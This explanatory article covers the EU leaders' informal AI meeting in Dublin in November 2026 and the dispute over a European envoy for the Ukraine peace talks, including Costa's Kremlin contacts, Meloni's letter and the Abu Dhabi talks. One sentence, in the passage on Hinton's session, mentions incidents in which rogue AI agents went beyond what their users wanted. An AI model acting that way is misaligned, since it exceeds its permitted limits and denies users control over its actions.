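# The dispute over a European envoy for Ukraine peace talks at the EU leaders' AI meeting in Dublin, November 2026

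## What was the Dublin meeting, and what were leaders due to discuss?

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the 27 European Union countries met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Ten days earlier, AI had been the only announced subject. By the time the leaders arrived, much of the attention had shifted to who should speak for Europe in the talks on ending Russia's war in Ukraine. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026), published early that morning before the meeting began, described the dispute as "set to dominate" the day.

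### The European Council and its informal meetings

The leaders meet as the European Council, which consists of the heads of state or government of the 27 EU countries, its own president, and the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Most countries send a prime minister or chancellor, and a few send a president. In *Οι ευκαιρίες και προκλήσεις της ΤΝ στην Άτυπη Σύνοδο Κορυφής στο Δουβλίνο*, Γκιλδάκης (2026) reported from Dublin for the Cyprus News Agency that President Nikos Christodoulides of Cyprus and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were attending.

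Under the Treaty on European Union, the European Council sets the union's general direction and priorities but does not make laws. It normally acts by consensus, and many formal EU decisions on foreign and budget policy need unanimity, so a single government can hold them up. Hungary held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, which went through only shortly before the leaders' meeting of April 2026, according to Papunen and Zamponi (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service.

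António Costa, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been the full-time president of the European Council since December 2024. He calls and chairs its meetings and looks for a position everyone can accept, but has no vote. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief (formally the High Representative), also matters for the Ukraine question. She takes part in the European Council's work but is not a member.

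Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister (Taoiseach), hosted the meeting, and Costa chaired it. In the second half of 2026, Ireland held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate and pass laws. This body is separate from the European Council, which brings together national leaders. The presidency moves to another country every six months, and the country that holds it usually hosts an informal leaders' meeting, as Denmark did in October 2025 and Cyprus in April 2026.

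The presidency has rather little influence over foreign policy, since the High Representative chairs the foreign ministers' meetings, but it has more influence over money. In *Press remarks by President António Costa*, Costa expected Ireland to play "a crucial role" in negotiating the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Part of Europe's AI policy depends on that budget, because the EU wants to support seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for training advanced models. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the morning of the meeting that the plan had yet to get properly under way because governments were still fighting over how much the new budget should spend on competitiveness.

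The Dublin meeting could not end that fight, because informal meetings of EU leaders do not produce written conclusions. The same leaders attend regular summits, where they finish conclusions that national officials have negotiated beforehand and that then guide the Commission and the ministers. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* gives the purpose of the informal format as "open political discussion and strategic reflection". Leaders can still issue a joint text if they all agree, as they did at Versailles in March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but such a text has only political force.

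In practice, EU leaders tend to meet informally shortly before the summit where they make decisions. In Copenhagen in October 2025, they discussed defence projects (including a "drone wall"), more money for Ukraine and a nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia. Costa said the regular summit three weeks later would be "decision time", according to Epthinktank (2025), the European Parliament's research blog.

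Costa also likes to give informal meetings a single theme. In his invitation to a retreat on the EU's single market, *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, Costa (2026) recalled devoting an informal session in 2025 to defence and asked for "the same political impulse" on competitiveness. He credited the defence session with "a strong boost" to European defence, though he was judging a meeting he had organised himself. The Dublin meeting was to do for AI roughly what those two meetings had done for defence and competitiveness. But leaders soon turn to other business even when a meeting has a theme. At the April meeting in Cyprus, they discussed the Middle East, defence, energy, competitiveness, Ukraine and the budget within two days, as Papunen and Zamponi describe.

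All this limits what anyone could expect from the 13 November meeting. On AI, the leaders could tell the Commission and their own ministers what they wanted, and leave decisions on funding and legislation to later meetings. On Ukraine, the format allowed them to agree on who should represent them. But the meeting would produce no negotiated conclusions, so leaders might later give different accounts of what they had agreed.

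### The plan for the day

By 21 July, Costa was planning a leaders' debate on AI for one of the year's three remaining summits, in October, November or December, though the agenda was not yet settled, according to a Politico report relayed in RANE's *EU leaders to hold first dedicated AI debate by year end* (2026). The November summit was the informal one, and choosing it suggests that Costa wanted a debate more than a set of decisions.

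The EU had been regulating AI for years and had passed its main law on the technology, the AI Act, in 2024. Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year*, again drawing on Politico, attributed the decision to hold the meeting to a realisation that AI had outgrown regulation and become a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence". Europe had a recent reason to see AI this way, because in June Washington had temporarily cut off foreign access to the most powerful models of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) describes the "jitters" this caused in Europe about relying on American technology. The June episode could have prompted the Dublin meeting, since the timing fits, but Costa gave a more general reason in public.

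On 3 November, Costa (2026) invited the leaders to Dublin in a letter, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*. The summary line that the Council published with the letter mentions only artificial intelligence. "A first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed," Costa wrote, as quoted by Stanciuc. A longer extract in The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) gives the speed of AI's development as the reason. Leaders were to discuss AI's opportunities and its effects on economies and societies.

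The same evening Costa posted a shorter version on X with three aims for the EU: to become more competitive in AI, gain "AI sovereignty", and contribute to international cooperation on governing the technology. Sovereignty here roughly means being able to build and run AI systems without depending on suppliers that a foreign government could cut off. Teraz.sk's *Lídri EÚ budú v Dubline rokovať o umelej inteligencii a jej vplyve* (2026), a report from the Slovak news agency TASR, gives a slightly different list, which also omits Ukraine: competitiveness, technological sovereignty, *bezpečnosť* (a word that covers both safety and security), and the consequences of AI's rapid development.

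Costa planned two exchanges for the day, each with an outside guest. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) lists the planned speakers and their topics.

The first exchange concerned Europe's position in the global AI race, and the guest was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral AI. Mistral is generally considered Europe's best AI model developer, though Hürriyet Daily News adds that its technology trails that of its American and Chinese competitors. According to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026), a steering note prepared for the leaders said that companies based outside Europe supply key parts of everything AI needs: computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models. It said any improvement would depend on public and private investment, new infrastructure,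 and clean energy that companies can afford. Mensch was an obvious person to ask about this, but he also had an interest in the outcome, since Mistral would very likely benefit if Europe decided to spend more on home-grown AI.

The second exchange, with Geoffrey Hinton, was about AI's effects on society, specifically safety, cybersecurity and jobs. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks and has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI's dangers. Stanciuc mentions a year of incidents with rogue AI agents, programs that act on their own and had gone beyond what their users wanted. In September, large American technology companies had signed a code of conduct in response to such concerns, but The Brussels Times notes that the code is voluntary and that many scientists still wanted internationally coordinated rules.

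According to Xinhua, the European Council described the meeting as the "first dedicated strategic discussion on AI" among EU leaders. The word "dedicated" matters because leaders had discussed AI before, but as one item under a wider heading such as digital policy. At a summit in October 2020, for instance, they asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems. Ministers and the European Parliament had done the detailed work on the AI Act. The new plan for Dublin was for leaders to spend their own time on AI and to discuss power and dependence first, with regulation as one part of the answer.

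The word "summit" has caused some confusion because Dublin had already hosted an AI summit that autumn. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* describes an event on 14 October for politicians, company heads, investors and academics, which opened a month of AI events due to end in Brussels on 17 November. Ireland's enterprise department organised the October summit. The leaders' meeting came under the Taoiseach's department and included only the 27 national leaders, the heads of the EU institutions and the two invited speakers.

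By the day of the meeting, the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) gave the subject as "AI and support for Ukraine". Ukraine was added after two American envoys flew into Dublin to see its president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Newpost's *Σύνοδος στο Δουβλίνο* (2026) lists a third subject, the presidency of the European Central Bank. Two sessions on AI would have filled the one-day meeting, so the added subjects had to shorten those sessions or lengthen the day.

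### The gathering of the day before, and the smaller groups

Zelenskyy was in Dublin for a different meeting, the ninth summit of the European Political Community, held at the same convention centre on 12 November. The forum includes nearly every country in Europe, whether or not it belongs to the EU. French president Emmanuel Macron proposed it in 2022 after Russia's invasion, and it has met about twice a year since. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Meeting of the European Political Community (EPC)* describes its business as informal political and strategic discussion. It has no powers over its members. The European Council's *Meeting of the European Political Community, 2 October 2025* (2025) gives an example of a summit's format, with one session for everyone followed by several simultaneous roundtables on narrower subjects.

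Martin called the Dublin edition "the biggest gathering of international leaders that Ireland has ever hosted". Stanciuc counts about 50 leaders, and Observador's *Líderes de mais de 40 países da Europa reúnem-se em Dublin* (2026) gives a figure of more than 40 countries. The figures are compatible because the heads of international institutions also attend. The agenda included the war in Ukraine and recent hybrid attacks on European countries (sabotage, cyberattacks and similar acts short of open war). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, attended as a guest.

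Holding the two meetings back to back is normal, as in Copenhagen in 2025, and saves leaders a journey. It also brings EU leaders to their own meeting straight after a day with countries, notably Britain and Ukraine, that have a large stake in European security but no seat in the European Council.

Britain's position explains why so much European diplomacy on Ukraine takes place in groups that are not EU bodies. The largest is the coalition of the willing, which Britain and France have led since early 2025. Its members are preparing security guarantees for Ukraine, which are commitments meant to deter Russia from attacking again after a peace agreement. Several members, including Canada, are outside the EU.

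The E3 and E5 are much smaller groups. The E3 is France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which first worked together under that name in the nuclear talks with Iran in the 2000s. The E5 adds Italy and Poland. EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026) places all five countries in the coalition of the willing.

These groups are useful because they are small and contain most of Europe's military strength. Their small size also makes them an awkward fit for the European Council. Only two of the E3 countries are EU members, so the group leaves out 25 EU countries, and the E5 leaves out 23. The excluded governments have no say over what an E3 or E5 representative tells Moscow or Washington unless the 27 first agree on a mandate that sets out what the representative may offer, refuse or ask for.

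## Why was Europe without a negotiator, and how did the question reach Dublin?

Europe had no negotiator in November 2026 because its leaders had left the matter open in June, when few of them expected talks that a negotiator could attend. The United States revived the talks in the autumn, before the Europeans had agreed on anyone. In the meantime, officials from Brussels, Paris, Berlin and London did parts of the job in changing combinations, and by early November the Italian government had publicly complained about this.

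### The June quarrel over calls to the Kremlin

In the weeks before the EU's regular summit of 18 and 19 June, António Costa's office contacted the Kremlin. European Pravda's *Debate over EU-Kremlin contact dominates Ukraine discussions at Brussels summit* (2026) mentions two conversations between Pedro Lourtie, Costa's chief of staff, and Yuri Ushakov, Vladimir Putin's long-time foreign policy aide. The number of conversations and the names of the participants came from unnamed sources. The contact itself was confirmed the day before the EU summit, during the G7 summit in France.

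Costa defended the calls in the meeting, and an EU official relayed his explanation to reporters. According to *EU summit*, Euronews's live blog that day (Liboreiro, Vakulina and colleagues, 2026), he wanted the EU to be ready to defend its interests "when the right moment comes", and the contacts had been brief, with "no exchange on substance". *EU leaders disagree on creation of Kremlin back-channel amid Ukraine war* reports that he did not intend to mediate or to open a second track beside the American one (McNeil, 2026).

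Some leaders complained that Costa had not asked them first. EU sources answered that he had consulted some capitals before the calls, but not all, and the Euronews journalists also understood that he had not consulted broadly. Both accounts can be true, and neither helps Costa much, because he represents 27 governments and can expect the ones he skipped to ask why.

Poland and the Baltic and Nordic countries also objected to the calls themselves, Liboreiro and colleagues reported. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said that Europe "must not assume the role of a neutral mediator" and should strengthen Ukraine's position until the Kremlin had to negotiate seriously. Costa had also said that he did not want to mediate, so this part of the disagreement was probably about how a call from Brussels would look in Moscow.

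Other leaders backed Costa. Micheál Martin, whose country was about to take over the Council presidency, said that opening a channel was not a mistake and that he trusted Costa. Janez Janša, who had recently returned as prime minister of Slovenia, welcomed any step that could lead to negotiations. The EU official said a "number of leaders" called Costa the EU's "natural representative". As the meeting broke up, the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, shook Costa's hand and joked that they would send him to Moscow.

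German chancellor Friedrich Merz was more reserved. He said that Costa had an important role in representing the EU and preparing its summits, and that the leaders did not need to go beyond that for now. He then pointed to the diplomacy of the E3, a format he said had come about "at the explicit wish of Ukraine". Unofficial reports at the time suggested that the three countries were working on their own plan to bring Putin into negotiations.

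The June reports only partly support a division between backers of Costa and backers of the E3. Merz favoured the E3 for practical diplomacy, and a number of leaders favoured Costa. But the countries that most disliked the calls were all outside the E3, and they had no obvious reason to prefer being represented by Berlin, Paris and London. Many of them seem to have wanted nobody to talk to Putin yet. Ukraine's wishes did not settle the matter, because both sides could cite them. Merz pointed to Kyiv's support for the E3, while European Pravda notes that the Ukrainians had repeatedly urged the EU to play a stronger part in negotiations with Putin.

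Five months before Dublin, the leaders began arguing about who should talk to Russia while Volodymyr Zelenskyy was still in the room. The argument took up most of the hour and a half to two hours they spent on Ukraine after he left. It delayed a dinner on Chinese competition, the other main topic of the day.

The leaders took no formal decision. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, complained the next day that Europe could not even agree whether to hold talks or whom to put in charge of them, McNeil reported. That was a slight exaggeration. A diplomatic source told European Pravda that everyone thought it was too early to negotiate with Putin, and Costa's own team accepted that he would need a mandate from the other leaders before any talks on substance. All 27 leaders also adopted joint conclusions on Ukraine for the first time since March 2025. Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister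 who had refused to sign the earlier ones, had lost office in April. In the new conclusions, the leaders said they were ready to "step up" their engagement in the peace process, but not who would do it.

Putting off the choice was defensible in June. Europeans had discussed for months whether to appoint a mediator, and most had rejected the idea because they doubted that Putin would negotiate. Martin saw "no indications that Russia is coming to the table". The leaders would have fought among themselves over a representative who had no talks to attend. Naming one could also have made Moscow think that the Europeans were in more of a hurry than Russia was.

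Merz put the policy most plainly when he said of who should speak for the EU, "We will decide on that when talks come about." The weakness of waiting was that Washington and Moscow would determine when talks came about, so the 27 member states might have to choose at short notice.

The Kremlin's response gave the Europeans little reason to hurry. It said it was "ready for contact" with Europe if they stopped trying to talk to Moscow from a position of force. Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov meanwhile argued that the EU could not be an impartial broker, though Costa had not asked for that role.

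### Several tables at once

The American effort had stalled long before the June summit. Three rounds of talks early in the year produced no significant breakthrough, according to ABC News' *Russia and Ukraine hold nearly 4 hours of US-mediated talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. After February, the Russians, Ukrainians and Americans did not hold another three-way meeting for nine months. Al-Monitor's *US-mediated talks with Russia and Ukraine to start in Abu Dhabi* (2026), a report from the French agency AFP, explains that the American and Israeli war against Iran had sidelined the talks.

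Contacts increased again in the autumn. American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Miami. A senior official from Ursula von der Leyen's staff took part in a meeting in Oslo, and the leaders of Finland and Norway each spoke to Putin by phone. Finland's call is a little surprising, because in June the Nordic countries were among those unhappy with Costa for doing something similar through his chief of staff.

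On 4 and 5 November American and Ukrainian envoys came to Brussels for two meetings with NATO officials and the E3. The Italian newspaper il Giornale's *L'Europa agisca con coerenza, unità e determinazione* (2026) reports that until then Björn Seibert, von der Leyen's chief of staff, had represented the EU, and the E3 had dealt with security. Poland had joined the E3 on one occasion, and the group had widened to include Italy on another.

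Europeans had fairly senior officials in the preparatory talks, but none whom the 27 leaders had chosen and instructed. Seibert worked for the Commission president, and the French, German and British officials answered to their own governments.

The missing mandate mattered more as the Americans became more ambitious. *Trump envoys bring Russia and Ukraine together for first peace talks* (Rouhana, Reuters, 2026) reports that in the first week of November Donald Trump suggested a broad deal was possible that would both end the war and guarantee security in Europe. Kyiv and Moscow could in principle settle a ceasefire line with an American mediator, but every EU country expects a say on European security. Trump also hinted that Ukraine would lose land, predicting that it would end up with "a little bit different shape". According to Al-Monitor, both the Europeans and the Ukrainians feared that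 Washington would force Kyiv into a deal close to capitulation.

### Meloni's letter and Costa's reply

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, wrote to Costa on Thursday 5 November, and her office published the letter the same day. She asked the EU to decide "once and for all" who would represent it at the negotiating table, "and with what mandate". She said she had been requesting this for some time. In June she had talked publicly about an EU envoy and suggested that Russia would more readily accept one from a small country.

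Most of her complaint was a list of examples, which she wrote were only those from the past month. Europa Press' *Italia exige a la UE que designe a "una sola voz"* (2026) gives them at length: Miami, Oslo, the Finnish and Norwegian calls to Putin, a meeting of the coalition of the willing being prepared in Germany, and another in what she called the Berlin format, planned for the margins of the Dublin gathering. She added that week's technical meetings in Brussels, where she counted the Commission and only two member states, France and Germany. This agrees with il Giornale's list of participants, because the third E3 country, the United Kingdom, is not a member state. She ended with the talks due in Abu Dhabi, where she had heard of a European presence that nobody had properly specified.

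Euronews' *Italian PM slams EU’s fragmented approach to Ukraine peace talks* (2026) translates Meloni as saying that the many formats made Europe "less credible". She also thought that the image of disarray helped those who wanted the war to go on.

In her other argument, quoted in Il Tempo's *Ucraina, Meloni scrive a Costa* (2026), Meloni objected to people negotiating, without a mandate, commitments that Italy would later have to take on as well. This seems to me the stronger of the letter's arguments, since it would hold even if the competing formats had worked smoothly.

 

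Meloni denied wanting a seat for Italy "in this or that format", and wrote that she cared far more about the result. Self-interest may still have played some part. France, Germany and Britain already had leading roles in the preparatory talks, and Italy, as il Giornale points out, did not. A rule that nobody negotiates without a mandate from all 27 member states would have given Rome a veto over what Paris and Berlin could offer. Smaller countries would have gained the same veto, which may be why she could say the next day that many other leaders would agree with her.

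She proposed a fairly relaxed timetable, which followed the EU's usual procedure. She asked Costa to put the question on the programme in Dublin so that the leaders could formally decide at their December summit, after coordinating with Britain, Norway and other partners.

Costa replied that evening. He thanked her for setting out her concerns so clearly, agreed that Europe had to act with "coherence, unity and determination", and promised to reserve time for the subject in Dublin. He reminded her that he had raised it with the leaders several times, and said that in his view the EU's institutions should represent its interests, in line with the treaties. That position pointed towards offices like his own. LaPresse's *Ucraina, Meloni incassa l’apertura di Costa* (2026) reports that Meloni, at a trade fair on 6 November, welcomed the reply and thanked him for finding the time.

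Costa's invitation of 3 November presented the Dublin meeting as one about AI. On 5 November, eight days before the leaders met, he promised Meloni a discussion of Ukraine, and Europa Press reported this by half past ten that night. Any government that followed the exchange therefore had a week to prepare, although Politico reported that Ukraine joined the agenda at the last moment.

Politico's description fits other developments better. Ukraine entered the published title of the meeting late, and the American diplomacy of 12 November made the subject far more urgent than it had been a week earlier. Costa had promised time for a discussion, and Meloni had asked for a decision in December, so the prospect of choosing representatives in Dublin probably arose in the last day or two.

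### Who was in the room in Abu Dhabi?

The Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Steve Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, mediated as Trump's envoys. Kushner told the delegates that recent contacts with both sides had "narrowed the gaps" and that the Americans had ideas for bridging the rest.

Russia and Ukraine were still far from agreement. Russian forces held about a fifth of Ukraine. Putin wanted Ukrainian troops to leave four regions that Moscow had annexed in 2022 but never fully captured. He also wanted Ukraine to give up on joining NATO and accept strict limits on its armed forces. He refused a general ceasefire before a full settlement, saying Ukrainian troops would use it to rest and rearm. Kyiv had ruled out handing over the part of the Donetsk region that it still controlled. Both armies continued long-range strikes around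 the time of the talks. Shortly before the talks opened, according to Kyiv, a Russian strike killed 55 people who were queuing for humanitarian aid in a village near the front.

There were a few signs that Moscow was taking this round more seriously. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, attended for the first time, and NV's *Ukraine begins meeting with European and NATO representatives* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the delegation was of higher rank than before, which might point to more substantive negotiations. But Vladimir Medinsky, a Putin aide, led the Russian team, as he had in February, when Zelenskyy saw Medinsky's appointment as a delaying tactic and complained of his long lectures on history.

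The White House said in advance that the session would concentrate on future security guarantees for Ukraine. Europeans had an unusually direct interest in these because the coalition of the willing was preparing to provide them. Their governments could therefore have to pay for the guarantees, or send soldiers to uphold them, on terms others had negotiated.

Accounts differ on Europe's part in the Abu Dhabi discussions. The Brussels Times' *Europe picks its team for peace talks on Ukraine* (2026), written with the Belgian agency Belga, describes the Europeans as "excluded" from them. Costa and von der Leyen said the EU was represented. Zelenskyy spoke of separate formats, which best fits the reports from the day.

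Rustem Umerov, the head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, led the Ukrainian delegation and announced two meetings on the morning of 10 November. The Ukrainians first met representatives of Britain, France, Germany, Italy, NATO and the European Commission to align their positions. Umerov later confirmed that Witkoff and Kushner had joined them, as planned. The three-way talks with the Russians followed.

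The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *No European Diplomats Present at Trilateral Talks in Abu Dhabi* (2026) that no Europeans were at the second table. The report would be weak evidence alone, since Moscow had an interest in showing Europe on the sidelines, but it agrees with Umerov's account and with the Associated Press, which also describes the talks as three-way. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's military commander, was present and spoke, but he is an American officer and he spoke about what the US delegation hoped to achieve.

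The EU was therefore excluded from the negotiation with Russia but represented at the meeting that prepared it. Its claim to representation rests on the Commission's presence, since France, Germany and Italy attended as individual countries and Umerov's list includes nobody from Costa's office. The Commission's attendance may have been arranged late. On 5 November EU sources told Europa Press that no EU presence was planned in Abu Dhabi, although they may have meant only the three-way talks.

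The preparatory meeting let the Europeans tell the Ukrainians and the Americans what they would support before either group faced the Russians. But the Europeans could not respond when Medinsky's team made a proposal, or hear for themselves how the Americans described Europe's position. Five days after Meloni's letter, Italy now took part alongside the E3 countries, but its official had no more of a mandate from the 27 EU member states than the French or German one did.

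The first day of three-way talks lasted nearly four hours. US secretary of state Marco Rubio called it "very productive", and Zelenskyy found it "constructive and quite substantive", according to PBS News' *Russia and Ukraine hold nearly 4 hours of U.S.-mediated talks* (2026). Merz had told German television the evening before that he did not have very high expectations, and the outcome was closer to his view than to Rubio's. Raufoglu's analysis for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, *Abu Dhabi Talks Advance Diplomacy, Not Peace*, credits the two days with a modest humanitarian breakthrough but little tangible progress towards ending the war.

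### An offer overnight

Meanwhile Trump was preparing to discuss the matter with Putin in person. On 8 November he said he expected to meet Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, on 18 and 19 November. He also said he was "very close" to a deal on Ukraine but gave no terms, according to The Straits Times' *Trump thinks he will meet Xi and Putin at China APEC summit* (2026).

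When the EU leaders gathered in Dublin, the meeting between Trump, Xi and Putin was still only expected. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin to hold historic meeting in China next week* (2026) carried the White House's confirmation on 14 November, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda*, reported its opening on the 19th. But the prospect of the meeting was enough to upset Meloni's timetable, because if the leaders waited until December to choose a representative, Trump and Putin might by then have discussed Ukraine and European security face to face.

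During the night of 12 to 13 November, after the two American envoys had come to Dublin to see Zelenskyy, the United States indicated that Putin might be ready to let Europeans join the peace talks, according to The Brussels Times. Putin had not said this in public.

On Friday the Kremlin said that it had not yet agreed and was still waiting to understand Europe's "real intentions". This resembled its position in June, when it had also declared itself open to contact but attached a condition that left it free to refuse. The Europeans could hardly explain their intentions jointly before they had chosen who would speak for them, and even then Moscow could reject their choice.

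Merz dismissed this as "the Kremlin's usual game." He cited an understanding with Washington, spelled out the evening before, under which concrete talks would take place within weeks and Europeans would have a place in them for the first time. This suggests he did not count the preparatory meeting in Abu Dhabi, although Germany had taken part. In June he had wanted to wait until talks came about before choosing a representative. He now told reporters that talks were weeks away, relying on an American assurance that the Kremlin had yet to confirm.

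## Who wanted to speak for Europe, and on what grounds?

Asked after the Abu Dhabi talks about Europe's wish to join them, Jared Kushner joked that if the Europeans could find one person to speak for them, it would be "a bigger achievement than getting the Russians to include them". Keating (2026) quotes the remark in *National leaders are crippling the EU*, a column published on the morning of the leaders' meeting, and calls it incredible that Europe still had no answer.

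Some leaders had named António Costa as a possible envoy, and one had also named José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission. Kaja Kallas had put herself forward. Friedrich Merz and Emmanuel Macron were defending the places that Germany and France already had. Leaders disagreed about who would do the job best, and much of the argument was about what the job involved.

### One person or several?

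Giorgia Meloni wanted one representative for Europe. *Meloni scrive a Costa e mette l’Ue davanti a un bivio* (2026), in Secolo d'Italia, a newspaper close to her party, reduced her letter of 5 November to a choice between a single negotiator and an irrelevant Europe.

A single negotiator can work from one set of instructions and respond to a proposal on the spot. If half a dozen officials negotiate, each reporting to a different government, the Russians and the Americans can look for the one most willing to give way.

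But Meloni had asked both who would represent the EU and with what mandate, and an envoy could be appointed without a mandate. Her objection to people negotiating commitments that Italy would inherit was about the missing mandate, so a team with a common mandate would have met it about as well as an envoy with one.

Before the European Political Community met on 12 November, Volodymyr Zelenskyy called on the EU to decide quickly who would represent Europe, and he too suggested that it should ideally be one person, according to Keating (2026), in *EU foreign policy died in Dublin on Friday*. Keating adds, citing press reports, that Zelenskyy considered Kallas the natural choice. This is weaker evidence than the public appeal, because it is second-hand and Keating was arguing for Kallas.

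Zelenskyy's appeal is somewhat at odds with Merz's claim in June that the E3 format existed because Ukraine explicitly wanted it. Kyiv may well have wanted both the E3 format and an EU representative. The E3 governments could supply weapons and guarantees, while an EU representative could discuss membership and money.

Costa thought one negotiator would not be enough. On 12 November he denied that the Europeans were divided and described them as a team, according to the German agency dpa-AFX (*Costa sieht Europa bei Ukraine-Gesprächen als Team*, 2026). He warned that Moscow would have to deal with different Europeans on different subjects (Observador, *Costa avisa que negociador da UE não pode abordar todos os temas*, 2026). He still wanted Europe to speak with "one clear and united voice", as he put it at a press conference on 13 November (刘, *EU institutions, E5 to represent Europe in Ukraine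 peace talks*, 2026). He evidently meant a common line that several people could deliver.

According to The Brussels Times, he said at the same press conference that only Ukraine could decide on its territory and sovereignty. He said the EU had a central role in Ukraine's accession, reconstruction and long-term prosperity, and that the coalition of the willing would examine security guarantees in close coordination with NATO.

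This is a good argument, because no European office has authority over everything Russia was asking for. *Who speaks for Europe?* (Ilves, 2026), an essay by a former president of Estonia, describes a Russian paper that The New York Times obtained. Russia wanted NATO to return to its 1997 lines and take no new members, and it wanted Britain and France to stop extending their nuclear protection to European allies. Only NATO members can respond to the demands about NATO, and only Britain and France can respond to the one about their nuclear weapons. All 27 EU governments have to agree to lift EU sanctions.

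Negotiators in peace talks trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Russia might accept stronger guarantees for Ukraine in return for an early end to sanctions, and someone on the European side would have to judge the two together. Michel Barnier did this for the EU in the Brexit negotiations, speaking for 27 governments on money, citizens' rights and the Irish border, with specialists supporting him on each. His task was easier in one respect, because most of what he negotiated fell within the EU's powers and the governments had given him detailed written instructions. An EU envoy on Ukraine would have faced questions about soldiers and nuclear weapons, which no EU institution controls.

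Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, said the most important thing was for the Europeans to have a collective strategy, which someone could then lead, according to RTP's *Montenegro sugere António Costa ou Durão Barroso para representar a Europa* (2026).

### Costa, or someone from outside

Montenegro named Costa as his candidate from inside the EU institutions and Barroso, who led the Commission from 2004 to 2014, as his candidate from outside them. Both are former prime ministers of Portugal, though Montenegro said his government did not insist on the representative's nationality. His support for Costa crossed party lines, since Costa comes from the rival Socialist party, while Barroso once led Montenegro's own party.

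Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, suggested António Costa as Europe's representative on 12 November, according to Tageblatt's *Wer soll Europäer bei Ukraine-Gesprächen vertreten?* (2026). Micheál Martin had suggested Costa in June and said there was "some distance to go" before serious negotiations, according to The Irish Times' *António Costa should represent EU in future Ukraine peace talks, Martin says* (2026).

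The best argument for Costa is that he works for all the leaders. They elected him, he consults them before every summit, and he cannot hold national office. He also meets presidents and prime ministers as their counterpart, which would matter if Vladimir Putin took part in person.

Costa's named supporters came from fairly small countries, probably because Luxembourg, Ireland and Portugal could not expect seats in the E3 or E5. If Costa instead negotiated on instructions from all 27 member states, Frieden would have as much say over those instructions as Merz.

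But Poland and the Baltic and Nordic countries had objected to calls from Costa's office to the Kremlin in June, and Merz had seen no need for Costa to go beyond his existing job. Negotiating might also have conflicted with Costa's main task of finding agreement among the leaders, since he would have had to bring back terms that some of them disliked and then chair the argument about accepting them. His first term runs only until the end of May 2027, though the leaders can renew it once.

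Nor does Costa seem to have asked for the whole job. If no single negotiator could cover every subject, that applied to him too.

Barroso would have been outside the rivalry between Brussels offices, and he knew Putin from a decade of summits, but their relationship had ended badly. According to press reports in 2014, Barroso told EU leaders that Putin had boasted to him by phone that he could take Kyiv in two weeks, and the Kremlin protested when the remark leaked. Barroso also held no office in 2026, so all his authority would have come from his instructions, and the leaders had not yet agreed on any.

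### The large states, Britain and the countries nearest Russia

Europa Press' *París y Berlín defienden su sitio en conversaciones sobre Ucrania* (2026) reported that on 12 November Merz and Macron defended their countries' place in the talks, while other members asked for a single EU voice. In June, Merz had already cited Ukraine's wishes.

The practical case for the E3 is stronger. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and they lead the coalition of the willing. Germany is one of Ukraine's largest suppliers of arms and money. The three governments can promise soldiers or air defences if an agreement needs them, which Costa and Kallas cannot. The E3 could also work quickly. In November 2025, when the Americans produced a 28-point peace plan that alarmed Kyiv, the three countries drafted a European counter-proposal within days, which all 27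 EU governments together would have struggled to do.

But the E3 could not deliver the EU's part of a settlement, because sanctions, EU membership for Ukraine and money from the EU budget all depend on governments outside the group. The American plan of 2025 also proposed uses for the Russian central bank money frozen by the EU, most of it held in Belgium. Belgium belongs to neither the E3 nor the E5, yet it would have faced much of the legal risk if others had given up the money in negotiations. Meloni's argument about commitments made without a mandate applied at least as well to Belgium as to Italy.

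Ilves attacks the large states on their record. France and Germany spent eight years in talks with Russia about Ukraine, but Russia still launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, promising to respect Ukraine's borders. The criticism of France and Germany is fair, although it is hard to know whether an EU official would have got further with Putin. The criticism of Britain is weaker, because Russia made the same promise and was the one that broke it.

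Europe had once combined the E3 with an EU representative. The three foreign ministers began nuclear talks with Iran in 2003 on their own initiative. Javier Solana, then the High Representative, joined them the following year, and his successors coordinated the wider group that reached the 2015 agreement. This gave the other EU governments someone at the talks who also answered to them. But repeating this in 2026 would have meant sending Kallas, and Britain was no longer a member state.

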